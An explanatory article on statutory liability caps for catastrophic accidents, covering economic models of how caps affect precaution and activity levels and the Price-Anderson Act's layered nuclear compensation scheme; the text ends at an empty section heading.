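# Statutory liability caps for catastrophic accidents and their effect on precaution

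## What is a statutory liability cap?

A statutory liability cap is a limit, set by law, on the damages an injurer must pay for one accident. A company that is liable for an accident ordinarily owes damages for all the harm, but under a cap it owes no more than a stated sum, however large the harm. Legislatures have set caps for shipowners, reactor operators and oil companies, among others. Many of the activities these caps cover carry tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss.

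Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets stores fuel beside a town, and a statute caps its liability at $100 million per accident. A tank explodes and causes $400 million of harm to people, houses and businesses. The company has enough assets to pay for all of the harm, but because of the cap it pays only $100 million. The other $300 million, the harm above the cap, is the excess loss. If nobody else covers it, the victims bear it, and if they share the $100 million in proportion to their losses, each recovers 25 cents on the dollar. If the government covers the excess loss, taxpayers bear it, and if a compensation fund covers it, whoever pays into the fund bears it.

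### The legal and insurance terms

A cap matters only when some other rule makes the company liable. Under strict liability, an injurer must pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, it pays only for harm that comes from a failure to take reasonable care. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of the subject, describes negligence as the dominant rule and strict liability as reserved mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Under strict liability, the fuel company owes $100 million after the explosion even if it took reasonable care. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing, and the town bears the full $400 million with or without a cap.

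The prospect of paying can affect two decisions a firm makes. The first is how much precaution to take. Precaution is anything the firm does at its own expense that makes an accident less likely or less harmful, such as installing thicker tank walls or training its crew better. The second is the activity level, which is how much of the dangerous activity the firm carries on, including whether it operates at all.

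Firms rarely face this prospect alone, because they buy liability insurance, under which the firm pays a premium and the insurer pays the damages. Insurance creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. An insurer can limit this problem if it can see what the firm does and charge careful customers less. In a nuclear example from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), an insurer can verify at low cost that a utility has installed a safety device, but may find it hard to judge how well the utility trains its reactor operators, so the insured utility has less reason to spend on training. Most premiums are due in advance, but a retrospective premium is due only after an accident, and American reactor owners owe such premiums to a common pool.

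An indemnity is a promise to pay damages that another party owes. In this field, a government usually makes the promise. For example, the US Department of Energy may indemnify the contractors who run its nuclear sites for their entire liability, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Both an indemnity and a cap reduce what the firm pays, but only a cap reduces what victims can claim.

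Channeling means placing all liability for an accident on one party, such as the reactor operator, so that victims need not work out whether the designer, builder or parts supplier was at fault. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International distinguishes two methods. International nuclear conventions make the operator the only party legally liable to victims, while American law achieves nearly the same result by requiring the operator to indemnify others.

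A firm is judgment-proof when it owes more in damages than its assets and insurance can pay. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, since it loses everything either way. It also has little reason to insure, because 70% of the premium for full coverage would go toward the $70,000 of liability that it would never have paid. This is one reason some laws require insurance.

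### What a cap is not

If the fuel company had $60 million in assets instead of $1 billion, and no insurance, the victims could collect at most $60 million after the explosion. The $100 million cap would make no difference, because the company would run out of money before reaching it.

Unwritten limits like this are common. In *Some comments on de facto limits on liability*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Solomon and Okrent (1977) examined a dam rupture, an aircraft crash into a sports stadium, a chemical plant accident, a shipping disaster and a toxic drug. They estimated that each was at least about as likely in a given year as a major nuclear accident, and found that the potential liability far exceeded the money available to pay it. A cap should therefore be compared with what the firm could have paid, not automatically with full payment. For a small firm, that amount may be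 less than the cap.

People also confuse caps with the limited liability of shareholders. A corporation owes its own debts, and its owners ordinarily lose no more than they invested. The fuel company's shareholders may lose the full value of their shares, but the victims cannot take the shareholders' houses. The company itself still owes the full damages, even if paying them takes all its assets, whereas a statutory cap would limit what it owes. Owners can still use limited liability to create something close to a private cap by placing a dangerous business in a subsidiary with few assets. Hansmann and Kraakman report in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that this seemed to be the main way tobacco and hazardous-waste companies shielded their assets.

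When a debtor cannot pay everyone, bankruptcy divides what it has left among its creditors. Hansmann and Kraakman explain that accident victims are paid after secured creditors (lenders with a claim on particular property) and share the remainder with the general creditors. If a bank holds a $40 million mortgage on the smaller fuel company's site, the victims and the general creditors share the remaining $20 million. Verstein adds that a company can harm millions of people and go bankrupt, leaving them almost nothing, while its shareholders keep the profits. But a bankrupt company still loses what it has, whereas the billion-dollar company with a cap pays its $100 million and keeps $900 million.

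A safe harbor protects a firm from some lawsuits if the firm meets stated conditions, and it need not specify a sum of money. For example, the U.S. Code's *Liability of barge removal contractors* protects a contractor who removes a barge under the federal scheme from liability for damage done in the work, except in cases of willful misconduct or gross negligence (carelessness far worse than an ordinary lapse). This protection does not cover personal injury or death. A firm pays nothing for harm that a safe harbor covers, but it faces ordinary liability with no ceiling if it fails the conditions.

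| Rule | What it limits | Under what conditions | Who bears the unpaid harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory liability cap | The damages a firm owes for one accident | The accident falls under the statute; some caps lapse after serious misconduct | Victims, taxpayers or a fund |
| Limited liability of shareholders | The owners' losses, to what they invested | The debt belongs to the corporation, not to its owners personally | Victims and other creditors, once the company's assets run out |
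| Bankruptcy | What creditors can collect | The debtor cannot pay all it owes | Victims and other unpaid creditors |
| Safe harbor | The lawsuits that can succeed against a firm | The firm meets the stated conditions | Victims, from the first dollar, for the harm it covers |

### Fixed and breakable caps, backed and unbacked caps

Some caps apply however badly the firm behaved, while others depend on its conduct. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters*, a company responsible for an oil spill loses its cap if gross negligence, willful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety rule caused the spill. It can also lose the cap by failing to report the spill or to cooperate in the cleanup.

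Shipping law has a different kind of breakable cap. A shipowner may limit its liability only if it lacked "privity or knowledge" of the fault, which means roughly that the owner neither took part in the fault nor knew of it. A legal commentary on Mondaq, a site for articles by law firms, stresses that the owner keeps the limit if the injured person cannot prove what caused the accident. The sums can be small. When the ordinary limit is too low to pay all losses in full, the U.S. Code's *Limit of liability for personal injury or death* guarantees at least $420 per ton of the vessel for injury and death claims, or $4.2 million for a ship of 10,000 tons.

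A breakable cap gives a firm a reason to follow the rules, since a violation could expose it to the entire loss. Under a fixed cap, a firm owes the same past the limit whether it was careful or reckless, so it lacks this incentive. The drawback of a breakable cap is that investors and insurers cannot know before the lawsuit whether the limit will hold. It offers them little reassurance about the worst accidents, because a violation may well come to light after an accident large enough to reach the cap.

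Caps also differ in whether anything guarantees payment up to the limit. A cap without a guarantee reduces what victims collect whenever the firm could have paid more. A cap with compulsory insurance ensures that the money up to the limit exists. The fuel company in the earlier example has $60 million. If the statute that caps its liability at $100 million also requires it to insure for that amount, victims collect $100 million instead of the $60 million they would have collected with no cap and no insurance. They still bear $300 million of the loss.

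Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care where insurers can observe what firms do and to reduce it where they cannot. Such requirements may also exclude some firms with low assets whose activity is worthwhile.

A fund is another form of backing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)* (2010), oil spill victims whose claims go unpaid can turn to a federal trust fund financed by a per-barrel tax on oil. The American nuclear system combines compulsory insurance with an industry pool, and leaves Congress to address harm beyond what the pool covers.

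A law can require insurance without capping liability. Nuclear laws generally oblige the operator to hold financial security, but *Nuclear Liability*, a workshop presentation (Vasquez Maignan, 2024), lists Germany, Japan and Switzerland among the few countries that do not limit the operator's liability. Japan's experience shows that unlimited liability may change little in practice. Media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service put the damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima reactor accident above $90 billion, and the Japanese government had to intervene financially even though the operator's liability was unlimited.

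### A subsidy, or a condition of operating at all

There are two rival readings of what caps do. The first is that a cap subsidizes tail risk. The firm keeps the profits of a dangerous activity in ordinary years, while other people bear part of the loss in a disastrous one, so the firm takes too little precaution and does too much of the activity. Economic theory directly supports this reading. Shavell concludes that ceilings on damages lead to "inadequate care and excessive activity levels" because they reduce a firm's expected payment below the harm it should expect to cause. Popper, in *Capping Incentives, Capping Innovation, Courting Disaster*, an article on the Gulf oil spill, calls arbitrary caps on civil damages bad public policy.

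On the second reading, the activity would not happen without a cap. No company would build the plant, no insurer would cover it, and the public would lose any benefits of the activity. According to Froggatt and Carroll, the international nuclear conventions originally aimed both to free a young industry from uncertainty over potentially enormous claims and to assure victims of clear procedures and some compensation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* credits the American cap with helping to encourage private investment, and the Congressional Research Service goes further, calling the limits "crucial" to the industry's start. These are informed judgments, but neither document tests them against what would have happened without a cap.

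Some evidence from another industry suggests that liability can drive companies out of a market. Econlib, an online economics library, reports that ten of the thirteen companies making vaccines for five serious childhood diseases left the business because of rising liability costs. That makes the second reading believable, but vaccine makers face a stream of claims from their own customers, which is a different problem from one catastrophe.

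Suppose the fuel company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion each year. The expected harm is then $400,000 a year, of which the company expects to pay $100,000 under the cap and the town to bear $300,000. If the company earns $2 million a year before any liability, it would operate with or without the cap, which merely adds to its profits at the town's expense. If it earns $250,000, it operates only because of the cap. Even then, the company's earnings do not cover the $400,000 of expected harm, so the activity is worth having only if customers and others gain at least $150,000 a year beyond what the company earns. A defender of the cap therefore has to show both that the company would not operate without it and that the company's operation is worth the full risk.

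The averages leave out fear of ruin, and much of the second reading depends on that fear. Owners might refuse to risk a $400 million claim even where the yearly average looks affordable. Shavell's survey allows for this. If injurers are risk-averse and have no insurance, the best level of liability is lower than the harm, but it equals the full harm if they can buy insurance on fair terms. The argument from ruin is therefore strongest for losses that insurers will not cover. It is weaker for large companies with many shareholders because, as Hansmann and Kraakman observe, investors can largely avoid the risk of any one company's ruin by spreading their money over many companies.

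The readings imply different results when a legislature raises or removes a cap. If the cap was a subsidy, most firms should stay in business and spend more on precaution, and only those whose activity was not worth its risk should leave. If firms needed the cap to operate, firms whose activity was worth its risk should also leave, or never enter.

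## How does a cap change the precautions a firm takes?

Economists approach this question with a model of a firm that weighs the cost of precaution against the damages it expects to pay. The firm spends x a year on precaution, and the yearly chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident does damage D. The most that the firm can lose to its victims is L, either because a statute caps its liability or because it has no more money. Under strict liability, the firm chooses x to minimize

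x + p(x) · min(D, L)

where min(D, L) means the smaller of the two amounts. The cost to society is x + p(x) · D, since somebody suffers the whole damage even if the firm does not pay for it. When L is at least as large as D, the two sums are identical, so the spending that is cheapest for the firm is also best for society. When L is smaller, the firm leaves part of the harm out of its calculation and spends too little.

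### One plant under five rules

An accident at a hypothetical plant would do $10 billion of damage. If the firm spends nothing on precaution, the chance of the accident is 1% a year. Spending x million dollars lowers that chance to p(x) = 0.01·e^(−x/10), so each additional $1 million cuts the remaining chance by about a tenth. If the firm must pay L when the accident happens, its expected payment is p(x) · L. Another $1 million of precaution is worth spending as long as a tenth of that expected payment is more than $1 million, so the firm keeps spending until the expected payment falls to $10 million a year.

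A firm that faces the full $10 billion stops spending on precaution at $23.0 million, when the chance of an accident is 0.1%. A firm with $2 billion in assets, no insurance and no cap stops at $6.9 million, when the chance is still 0.5%. Under a $500 million cap, the firm spends nothing on precaution. With no precaution, the chance of an accident is 1% and the firm's expected payment is $5 million, so spending the first $1 million would save it only about $500,000.

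Now suppose the cap is $4 billion and the law requires insurance up to that amount. The firm pays a premium instead of damages. If the insurer can see what the firm spends on precaution and sets the premium equal to the expected loss, the firm has the same reason to prevent accidents as if it had $4 billion of its own at stake. It spends $13.9 million on precaution, and the chance of an accident falls to 0.25%.

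| Rule | Precaution ($ million a year) | Yearly chance of an accident | Firm's total cost ($ million a year) | Cost to society ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, and the firm can pay | 23.0 | 0.1% | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| $4 billion cap, insured, premium depends on precaution | 13.9 | 0.25% | 23.9 | 38.9 |
| No cap, $2 billion in assets, no insurance | 6.9 | 0.5% | 16.9 | 56.9 |
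| $500 million cap | 0 | 1% | 5.0 | 100.0 |
| $4 billion cap, insured, same premium for every firm | 0 | 1% | 40.0 | 100.0 |

A firm with capped liability can take more precaution than a firm with unlimited liability and too little money to pay, but only if the cap is higher than the firm's assets, insurance backs the cap, and the premium depends on what the firm does. Without insurance, a $4 billion cap changes nothing for a firm that can pay only $2 billion. If the insurer charges every firm the same premium and covers everything up to the cap, the firm gains nothing from precaution and spends nothing on it, which is less than it would spend without insurance.

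The improvement comes from the insurance requirement, though, and the cap makes the improvement smaller. Suppose the law required the same $4 billion policy but set no cap. Victims could then claim the firm's own $2 billion on top of the insurance, and the firm would spend about $17.9 million on precaution instead of $13.9 million. A defender of the cap therefore has to argue that without it, insurers would not sell the policy or the firm would not operate.

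### Firms that cannot pay

The comparison with a firm that cannot pay comes from Shavell's 1986 judgment-proof argument. In his model, a firm with very few assets takes no precaution. Above some level of assets, it takes more precaution the more it has to lose. A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause also undertakes too many dangerous activities. One of his examples is a utility that has only $100 million to lose and therefore builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

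Such a firm rarely insures voluntarily because insurance would raise its costs. In the table, the firm with $2 billion pays $16.9 million a year in precaution and expected losses without insurance, and would pay $33.0 million with full cover at a fair price. Shavell finds that a firm in this position never buys cover if it cares only about average costs. A firm that dislikes risk does buy it, but only if its assets are above some critical level.

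Requiring firms to buy insurance makes them more careful only if insurers can observe their precautions. The same condition matters for any plan to insure developers of frontier AI. If insurers cannot observe precautions, firms cut back on them less when they keep some of their own money at risk. Shavell reports that most of the insurance statutes he examined let a firm count its own assets toward the required amount and insure only the shortfall. Under such a statute, a firm with $2 billion in the example would buy about $2 billion of cover. Even if its insurer could observe nothing, the firm would spend only about $50,000 a year less on precaution than it would with no insurance.

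Negligence makes firms more careful than strict liability does when the liability cap L is below the damage D, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing under negligence, while under strict liability care only makes a payment less likely. Suppose courts define reasonable care as spending $23.0 million a year. A firm would meet that standard if falling short could cost it at least about $3.7 billion, so a $4 billion cap would not reduce precaution. This requires courts to set the standard correctly and detect violations. Even then, a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may operate a plant that does more harm than good.

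### Bankruptcy can also raise spending

Shavell's 1986 model assumes that spending on precaution does not reduce the money victims can claim. This assumption suits precautions that consist of effort, such as driving attentively. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, considered precautions that cost money, which can leave less for victims, and concluded that a firm facing possible bankruptcy may take too little precaution or too much.

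*A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) models a firm with assets A that an accident would bankrupt. If the firm has already spent x on precaution, it has only A − x left to lose, so it minimizes x + p(x)·(A − x), where p(x) is the chance of an accident. Spending another dollar on precaution leaves it one dollar less to hand over after an accident. This saves it p dollars on average, so the dollar of precaution costs it only 1 − p. If the chance of an accident were 30%, the firm would bear 70 cents of that dollar on average, and victims would bear the other 30 cents through lower compensation. A firm whose assets are nearly enough to pay for the whole harm can then spend more on precaution than is best for society. Once its assets are clearly sufficient, its spending drops back to the best level.

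The discount is tiny for rare disasters. In the running example, a firm with slightly more than $10 billion in assets would overspend by about $10,000 a year on a budget of $23.0 million. Shavell notes more generally that the effect matters less as accidents become less likely.

The effect also disappears for a solvent firm under a statutory cap. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, compare such a firm to a person with two pockets, one for precaution and one for damages. Spending from the first does not reduce what is in the second. A company with a $500 million cap still owes up to $500 million however much it has spent on safety. Beard's result shows that fear of bankruptcy does not always reduce precaution, but it gives no reason to think this is also true of a cap.

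### Precautions that make an accident smaller

The precautions discussed so far prevent accidents. Others, such as lifeboats on a ship, reduce the damage. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest show that a limit on liability weakens the incentive to reduce damage much more than the incentive to prevent accidents. In one of their examples, a firm can lose at most 100 and the chance of an accident is 10%. If the firm does less to limit damage and the harm from an accident rises from 120 to 240, the expected harm doubles from 12 to 24, but the firm's expected payment stays at 10. If it instead does less to prevent accidents and their chance doubles to 20%, its expected payment doubles to 20.

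A firm may neglect measures that limit the damage from an accident even when they would bring the damage below the cap. Suppose a plant has a 0.1% chance of an accident each year, which the firm cannot change, but spending $5 million a year on containment and evacuation plans would reduce the damage from $10 billion to $3 billion. The spending is worthwhile because it prevents $7 million of expected harm a year. But under a $4 billion cap, a firm that takes the measures bears $8 million a year ($5 million in spending and $3 million in expected damages), while a firm that does nothing bears only $4 million. By Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest's formula, the cap would have to be at least $8 billion for the measures to be worth buying for the firm.

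They also find that a firm that can both prevent accidents and limit their damage may drop the damage-limiting measures and spend more than the optimal amount on prevention. This can happen under a statutory cap even without Beard's discount. A capped industry could then have a good record of avoiding accidents and still be poorly prepared for one. This matters for catastrophes because, in a very large accident, measures that limit the damage may protect more people than anything else the firm could have done.

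### Whether to operate at all

A liability rule can lead to the right precautions but the wrong level of activity. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) therefore compares liability rules by an activity's benefits as well as its costs. By that standard, the plant in the example should operate if it is worth more than $33.0 million a year, the sum of $23.0 million for the best precautions and $10.0 million in remaining expected harm. For simplicity, the example treats the plant's earnings before these costs as its whole value to society.

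If insurers offer full cover at a fair price, the firm's own costs are also $33.0 million, and it makes the right decision. If insurers instead charge twice the expected loss, the firm spends $30.0 million on precaution, because avoiding accidents now also saves it the markup, and pays a $10.0 million premium. Its total cost is $40.0 million, so it does not build a plant that would earn $35 million, even though the plant's social cost could be as low as $33.0 million.

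With a $4 billion cap, the same firm needs less of the expensive insurance. It spends $20.8 million on precaution and $10.0 million on the premium, $30.8 million in total, so it builds the plant. Precaution and expected harm together come to $33.3 million, so society gains $1.7 million a year.

That small gain depends on where the insurers' markup goes, which is $5.0 million, or half the premium. If the markup is extra profit, it moves money from the firm to the insurers and leaves society no poorer. If it pays for real costs, such as administration or capital held in reserve for a disaster, those costs belong in the total. Counting all $5.0 million would turn the gain of $1.7 million into a loss of $3.3 million. The argument for the cap works only if real costs make up less than about a third of the markup, or if another party, such as the government, can bear the risk above the cap more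 cheaply than insurers can.

The cap's effect also depends on what the firm would have to do without it. The example assumes that the firm would otherwise need full insurance cover, either because the law requires it or because its owners have $10 billion they want to protect. A company with $2 billion and no duty to insure faces costs of only $16.9 million, so it would build the plant with or without the cap.

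If premiums are fair, a plant that earns $30 million a year would cost the firm $33.0 million a year under full liability, so the firm does not build it. With the $4 billion cap, the firm's costs fall to $23.9 million, so it builds the plant and makes $6.1 million a year. Society bears $38.9 million a year in precaution and expected harm, a net loss of $8.9 million after counting the plant's earnings.

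Both firms could truthfully tell a legislature that they will not build without the cap. The same cap can correct for overpriced insurance at one plant and subsidize another that does more harm than good. When insurers charge double, the $4 billion cap makes it profitable to build every plant that earns between $30.8 million and $40.0 million. Those that earn less than $33.3 million are not worth their risk, even if the insurers' whole markup is profit.

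### What the cap is worth

A common way to value the subsidy is p · (D − L), the chance of an accident times the harm above the cap. For the $4 billion cap with fair premiums, this is 0.25% of $6 billion, or $15 million a year. Here p must be the chance of an accident under the cap. Using the 0.1% chance under full liability would give only $6 million, because it doesn't account for the precautions the firm stops taking when its liability is capped.

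The formula measures the expected harm the firm leaves to others, but the firm's gain is usually smaller. Horst (2006), in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, argues that most estimates of the nuclear subsidy overlook this. A firm that could not operate profitably under full liability would close, so the cap is worth no more to it than the profit it makes by staying open. For the plant that earns $30 million, that profit is $6.1 million a year, compared with the formula's $15 million. The $8.9 million difference is society's net loss from operating the plant.

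Horst also points out that bankruptcy already limits what a firm pays. Suppose a firm has $2 billion and a legislature caps its liability at $500 million. Under the formula, the subsidy is $95 million a year. But even without the cap, others would bear $40 million of expected harm that the firm could not pay for. The cap adds $55 million to that and saves the firm $11.9 million. The added $55 million matters to people who live near the plant, and the $11.9 million saving matters to anyone asking whether the firm would operate without the cap.

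### Losses that a cap does not touch

A firm can also lose its plant, income and reputation in an accident, and a cap on damages does not reduce these losses. In 1979 an accident damaged one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, with little or no harm outside the plant. Horst cites an estimate of $433 million for cleaning up the damaged reactor and another $250 million for retraining and improvements at the surviving one, which also stood idle for years. After a near-accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the owner reportedly spent hundreds of millions of dollars on repairs and replacement power. Unreliable plants are also expensive to run, so owners have a reason to maintain them even apart from the risk of an accident.

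Adding such losses to L includes them in the model. If a company with a $500 million cap and plenty of other assets would also lose a $3 billion reactor in the accident, it has $3.5 billion at stake. It then spends $12.5 million a year on precaution, compared with nothing in the earlier example. This is a serious objection to the claim that a low cap makes operators careless, but it only narrows the gap in precaution between capped and full liability. With the same reactor at risk and full liability for the $10 billion of damage, the company would spend $25.6 million a year, and the yearly chance of an accident would be 0.08%, compared with 0.29% under the cap.

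The company's own losses also do little to encourage precautions that mainly protect other people, such as evacuation plans. Horst notes that once an accident has destroyed the plant, a firm with no insurance or other valuable assets has nothing left to pay victims with, so the threat of liability means little to it.

Concern for reputation encourages precaution most when the victims are customers. Shavell observes that customers who know about a danger will pay more for a safer product, which gives the firm a reason to make it safer. People who live downwind of a plant may buy nothing from it, so they can't reward safety by paying more. Fines have been small compared with the other losses. According to Horst, the Davis-Besse fine was about $6 million, and the American nuclear industry's total fines stayed below $8 million in every year from 1975 to 1991. Criminal law can deter managers who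 would risk their company's money but not their own freedom, although Shavell adds that imprisonment is costly for society too.

Safety regulation can replace more of the incentive that a cap removes. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) lists four factors in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for all the harm, whether victims are likely to sue, and administrative costs. A cap leaves some harm uncompensated, as an injurer's lack of money does, so it strengthens the case for regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984) concludes that using both is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators know less than they need to.

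Even perfect safety rules leave the activity level too high. If regulators make the plant spend $23.0 million a year on precaution and a $500 million cap limits its liability, the firm's costs are $23.5 million a year. The firm will operate the plant if it earns $30 million a year, even though the plant costs society $33.0 million.

Horst describes a case in which a lower cap makes a regulated plant safer. Suppose a plant earns $20 million, and regulators want to keep it open because its customers would suffer without it. They can require safety spending only up to the point where the plant stops making money. If the firm can lose $2 billion in an accident, that limit is $15.9 million a year. A $500 million cap lowers the firm's expected damages, and regulators can make it spend the savings on safety. They can then require $19.3 million a year, which reduces the chance of an accident from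 0.20% to 0.15%. This works only if regulators know what the firm spends and can afford, and if they raise the standard when the cap comes down.

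## Who would pay for a reactor accident under the Price-Anderson Act?

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs the public's claims after a nuclear accident in the United States. If a large power reactor released radiation over a town today, private insurers would pay the first $500 million. The owners of all the country's large reactors would then together pay up to about $15.8 billion more. Nobody has a fixed duty to pay for harm beyond that, although Congress has promised to review the case.

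### The layers of cover

The owner of a large reactor must buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms. The American Nuclear Society, a professional association, notes that the required amount rose from $450 million to $500 million on January 1, 2024. Each policy covers a whole site, so a plant with three reactors has the same $500 million in coverage as a plant with one. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, the average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site.

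The second layer consists of retrospective premiums, which owners pay only if claims exceed the first layer or seem likely to. They have never had to pay one. The first layer covered even the Three Mile Island accident, which cost about $71 million in claims and legal expenses. In its latest adjustment for inflation, the NRC (2023) set the maximum premium at $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident, with no more than $24,714,000 due in any one year.

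If those premiums are not enough, each owner also owes a surcharge of up to 5%, or $7.9 million, which brings the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor. In *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023), the law firm Morgan Lewis describes the surcharge as a charge for administrative costs, but under the text of the Act it can go toward victims' claims as well as legal costs (OpenJurist, *42 U.S.C. § 2210*).

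The size of the pool depends on how many reactors belong to it. In July 2025 the NRC counted 95, made up of 94 operating reactors and San Onofre 1 in California, which still takes part. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), updated in August, also gives 94 licensed reactors. With 95 members, premiums and surcharges come to $15.8 billion, and the $500 million of insurance brings the total, which is also the liability cap, to $16.3 billion. The cap falls by $166 million whenever a reactor leaves the pool. It would rise by about $500 million if three closed reactors whose owners plan to restart them all joined.

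Victims have no claim against the operator or its suppliers for damages above the cap. Congress has promised to "thoroughly review" any accident that exceeds the limit and to take whatever action it finds necessary for full and prompt compensation. Within 90 days of a court's finding that claims may exceed the cap, the president must send Congress an estimate of the excess and at least one plan for paying all valid claims. The Senate has a fast procedure for voting on such a plan. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the Act does not specify where the money would come from. Congress could tax reactor owners, use general revenue or provide no money.

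### What victims would have to prove

Because of channeling, the insurance and the pool cover whoever is legally liable to the public. If a defective valve caused the release, victims would collect from the operator's cover and the valve's maker would pay them nothing itself, so liability to the public gives the maker no reason to take care. An investor that leases a reactor to a utility also owes nothing, unless it had actual possession and control of the reactor at the time.

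In 1966, many states had no strict liability rule for nuclear accidents, so victims there might have had to prove negligence. Congress responded with a rule that applies when the NRC formally declares a severe release of radiation an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The operator then cannot argue that it took reasonable care, that the victim was partly at fault, or that it has immunity as a charity or a public body. It also cannot argue that a claim is too old if the victim sues within three years of learning of the injury and its cause. The 1966 rule also had an outer limit of ten years from the accident. Congress extended that limit to twenty years in 1975 and removed it in 1988, which helps people whose illnesses appear decades later.

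Victims still have to show an injury or property damage, its value in money, and a causal link to the radioactive material, according to a draft NRC report to Congress in *SECY-21-0072*, which the agency's chairman edited (Hanson, 2021). The causal link may be hard to prove for an illness such as cancer, which has many other causes.

The operator therefore faces strict liability under a fixed cap. Unlike the oil spill law, the Act does not lift the cap for gross negligence or a broken safety rule. Punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish outrageous conduct, could in principle make a reckless operator pay more than an unlucky one, but the Act forbids them against anyone for whom the United States "is obligated to make payments" under an indemnity. District courts have disagreed about whether this protects every defendant with a federal indemnity agreement or only those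 for whom the government would have to pay. The draft Hanson edited recommends that Congress settle the question, but Congress left the provision unchanged when it renewed the Act in 2024.

### A $50 billion accident

Suppose an accident at a single reactor does $50 billion of harm to the public. For the draft report, the NRC collected estimates from reactor operators of the economic cost outside the plant in the most extreme accident they modeled. The figures ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion, so $50 billion is near the top. If legal costs are left aside, the layers would pay these amounts:

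| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Share of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | Private insurers | $0.50 billion | 1.0% |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of 95 reactors, $158.0 million per reactor | $15.01 billion | 30.0% |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners, $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion | 1.5% |
| Excess loss | Victims, unless Congress acts | $33.74 billion | 67.5% |

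If victims shared the money in proportion to their losses, each would recover a little under 33 cents on the dollar. Any legal costs the court allowed would come out of the same $16.3 billion.

The money would also arrive slowly. At $24.7 million per reactor, the pool collects about $2.3 billion a year, so collecting all the premiums takes seven years, with a smaller installment in the last. If the surcharge falls under the same yearly limit, it can also be collected in the seventh year. In the first year, insurers and owners together would provide about $2.8 billion, less than 6% of the damage. Only 15% of the capped total, or $2.4 billion, can be paid out before a federal court approves further payments, normally under a plan that ranks the claims and sets money aside for later illnesses. When the yearly limit leaves too little to pay valid claims, the NRC must ask Congress for an advance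 or, if Congress has authorized it, borrow from the Treasury. Later premiums repay the advance with interest.

The liability limit could be higher if an accident damaged several reactors on one site. The Congressional Research Service calculates a limit of $47.8 billion for a three-reactor accident like Fukushima, with owners paying a separate round of premiums for each damaged reactor. Every owner would owe about $498 million for each reactor it owns, and only $2.2 billion of the $50 billion would remain unpaid. The Service appears to count three separate accidents. A court that counted only one would presumably apply the ordinary $16.3 billion limit.

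### The operator's own share

In the $50 billion example, the owner of the damaged reactor owes at most $165.9 million in premiums and surcharge, which is 0.33% of the damage and about 1% of the money available to victims. The owner of every other reactor in the pool owes the same amount. A company with 20 reactors would owe $3.3 billion whether the accident happened at its own plant or a competitor's.

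A cap of $16.3 billion therefore gives a single operator much less reason to take precautions than its size suggests. The operator's insurers pay for the first $500 million of damage. Between that point and the cap, a company with one reactor pays about one cent of each additional dollar of damage, and the rest of the pool pays the remainder. Above the cap, the company pays nothing more. If all 95 reactors are equally risky, about 99% of the retrospective premiums this company should expect to pay are for accidents at other reactors, which it cannot prevent by spending more on safety at its own.

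The hypothetical plant from the previous section gives a rough sense of how much liability affects precaution. Each additional $1 million of yearly precaution cuts the remaining chance of an accident by about a tenth. Suppose an accident would destroy a $3 billion reactor and do $50 billion of harm to other people. With no liability, the owner would spend $11.0 million a year on precaution to protect the reactor. Adding its $165.9 million share of the pool raises that by only about $0.5 million. If the owner had to pay the entire $16.3 billion itself, and had the money, it would spend $29.6 million. The yearly chance of an accident would then be 0.05%, compared with 0.32% when the owner owes only its share of the pool. Real operators also face NRC safety rules and insurers' inspections, which the example leaves out, so it does not predict what they spend.

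The pool gives owners an interest in one another's safety, since an accident anywhere could cost each of them $166 million per reactor. But Congress could keep the cap at $16.3 billion and charge the operator that had the accident more than an equal share.

The size of any increase depends on what owners can afford. According to the analysis in Hanson's draft, the companies it examined could pay assessments of between $20 million and $50 million per reactor in a year, but smaller companies and owners of several reactors might struggle above that. An operator that had just lost its reactor would presumably be among the least able to pay. If an owner can't pay its premium on time, the NRC may pay in its place and recover the money later, for example through a claim on the plant and its revenues.

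### Contractors for the Department of Energy

Companies that run nuclear sites for the Department of Energy are covered by a separate part of the Act and pay no retrospective premiums. The department must agree to indemnify every contractor whose work carries a risk of nuclear liability, unless the NRC's part of the system already covers that work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the contractors' liability cap for accidents inside the United States has been $16.6 billion since the 2023 inflation adjustment. Taxpayers would pay the whole amount, except any part the department had required the contractor to insure.

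In its report to Congress, the Department of Energy (2023) argued that the indemnity supports nuclear safety and has no adequate alternative. The indemnity may well be necessary to attract contractors, but it removes damages as a reason for them to take care, so other penalties have to give them one. The department can fine contractors for safety violations, although it can't fine a nonprofit contractor more than its management fee. Employees and directors who knowingly and willfully break nuclear safety rules can face criminal penalties.

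### From federal money to an industry pool

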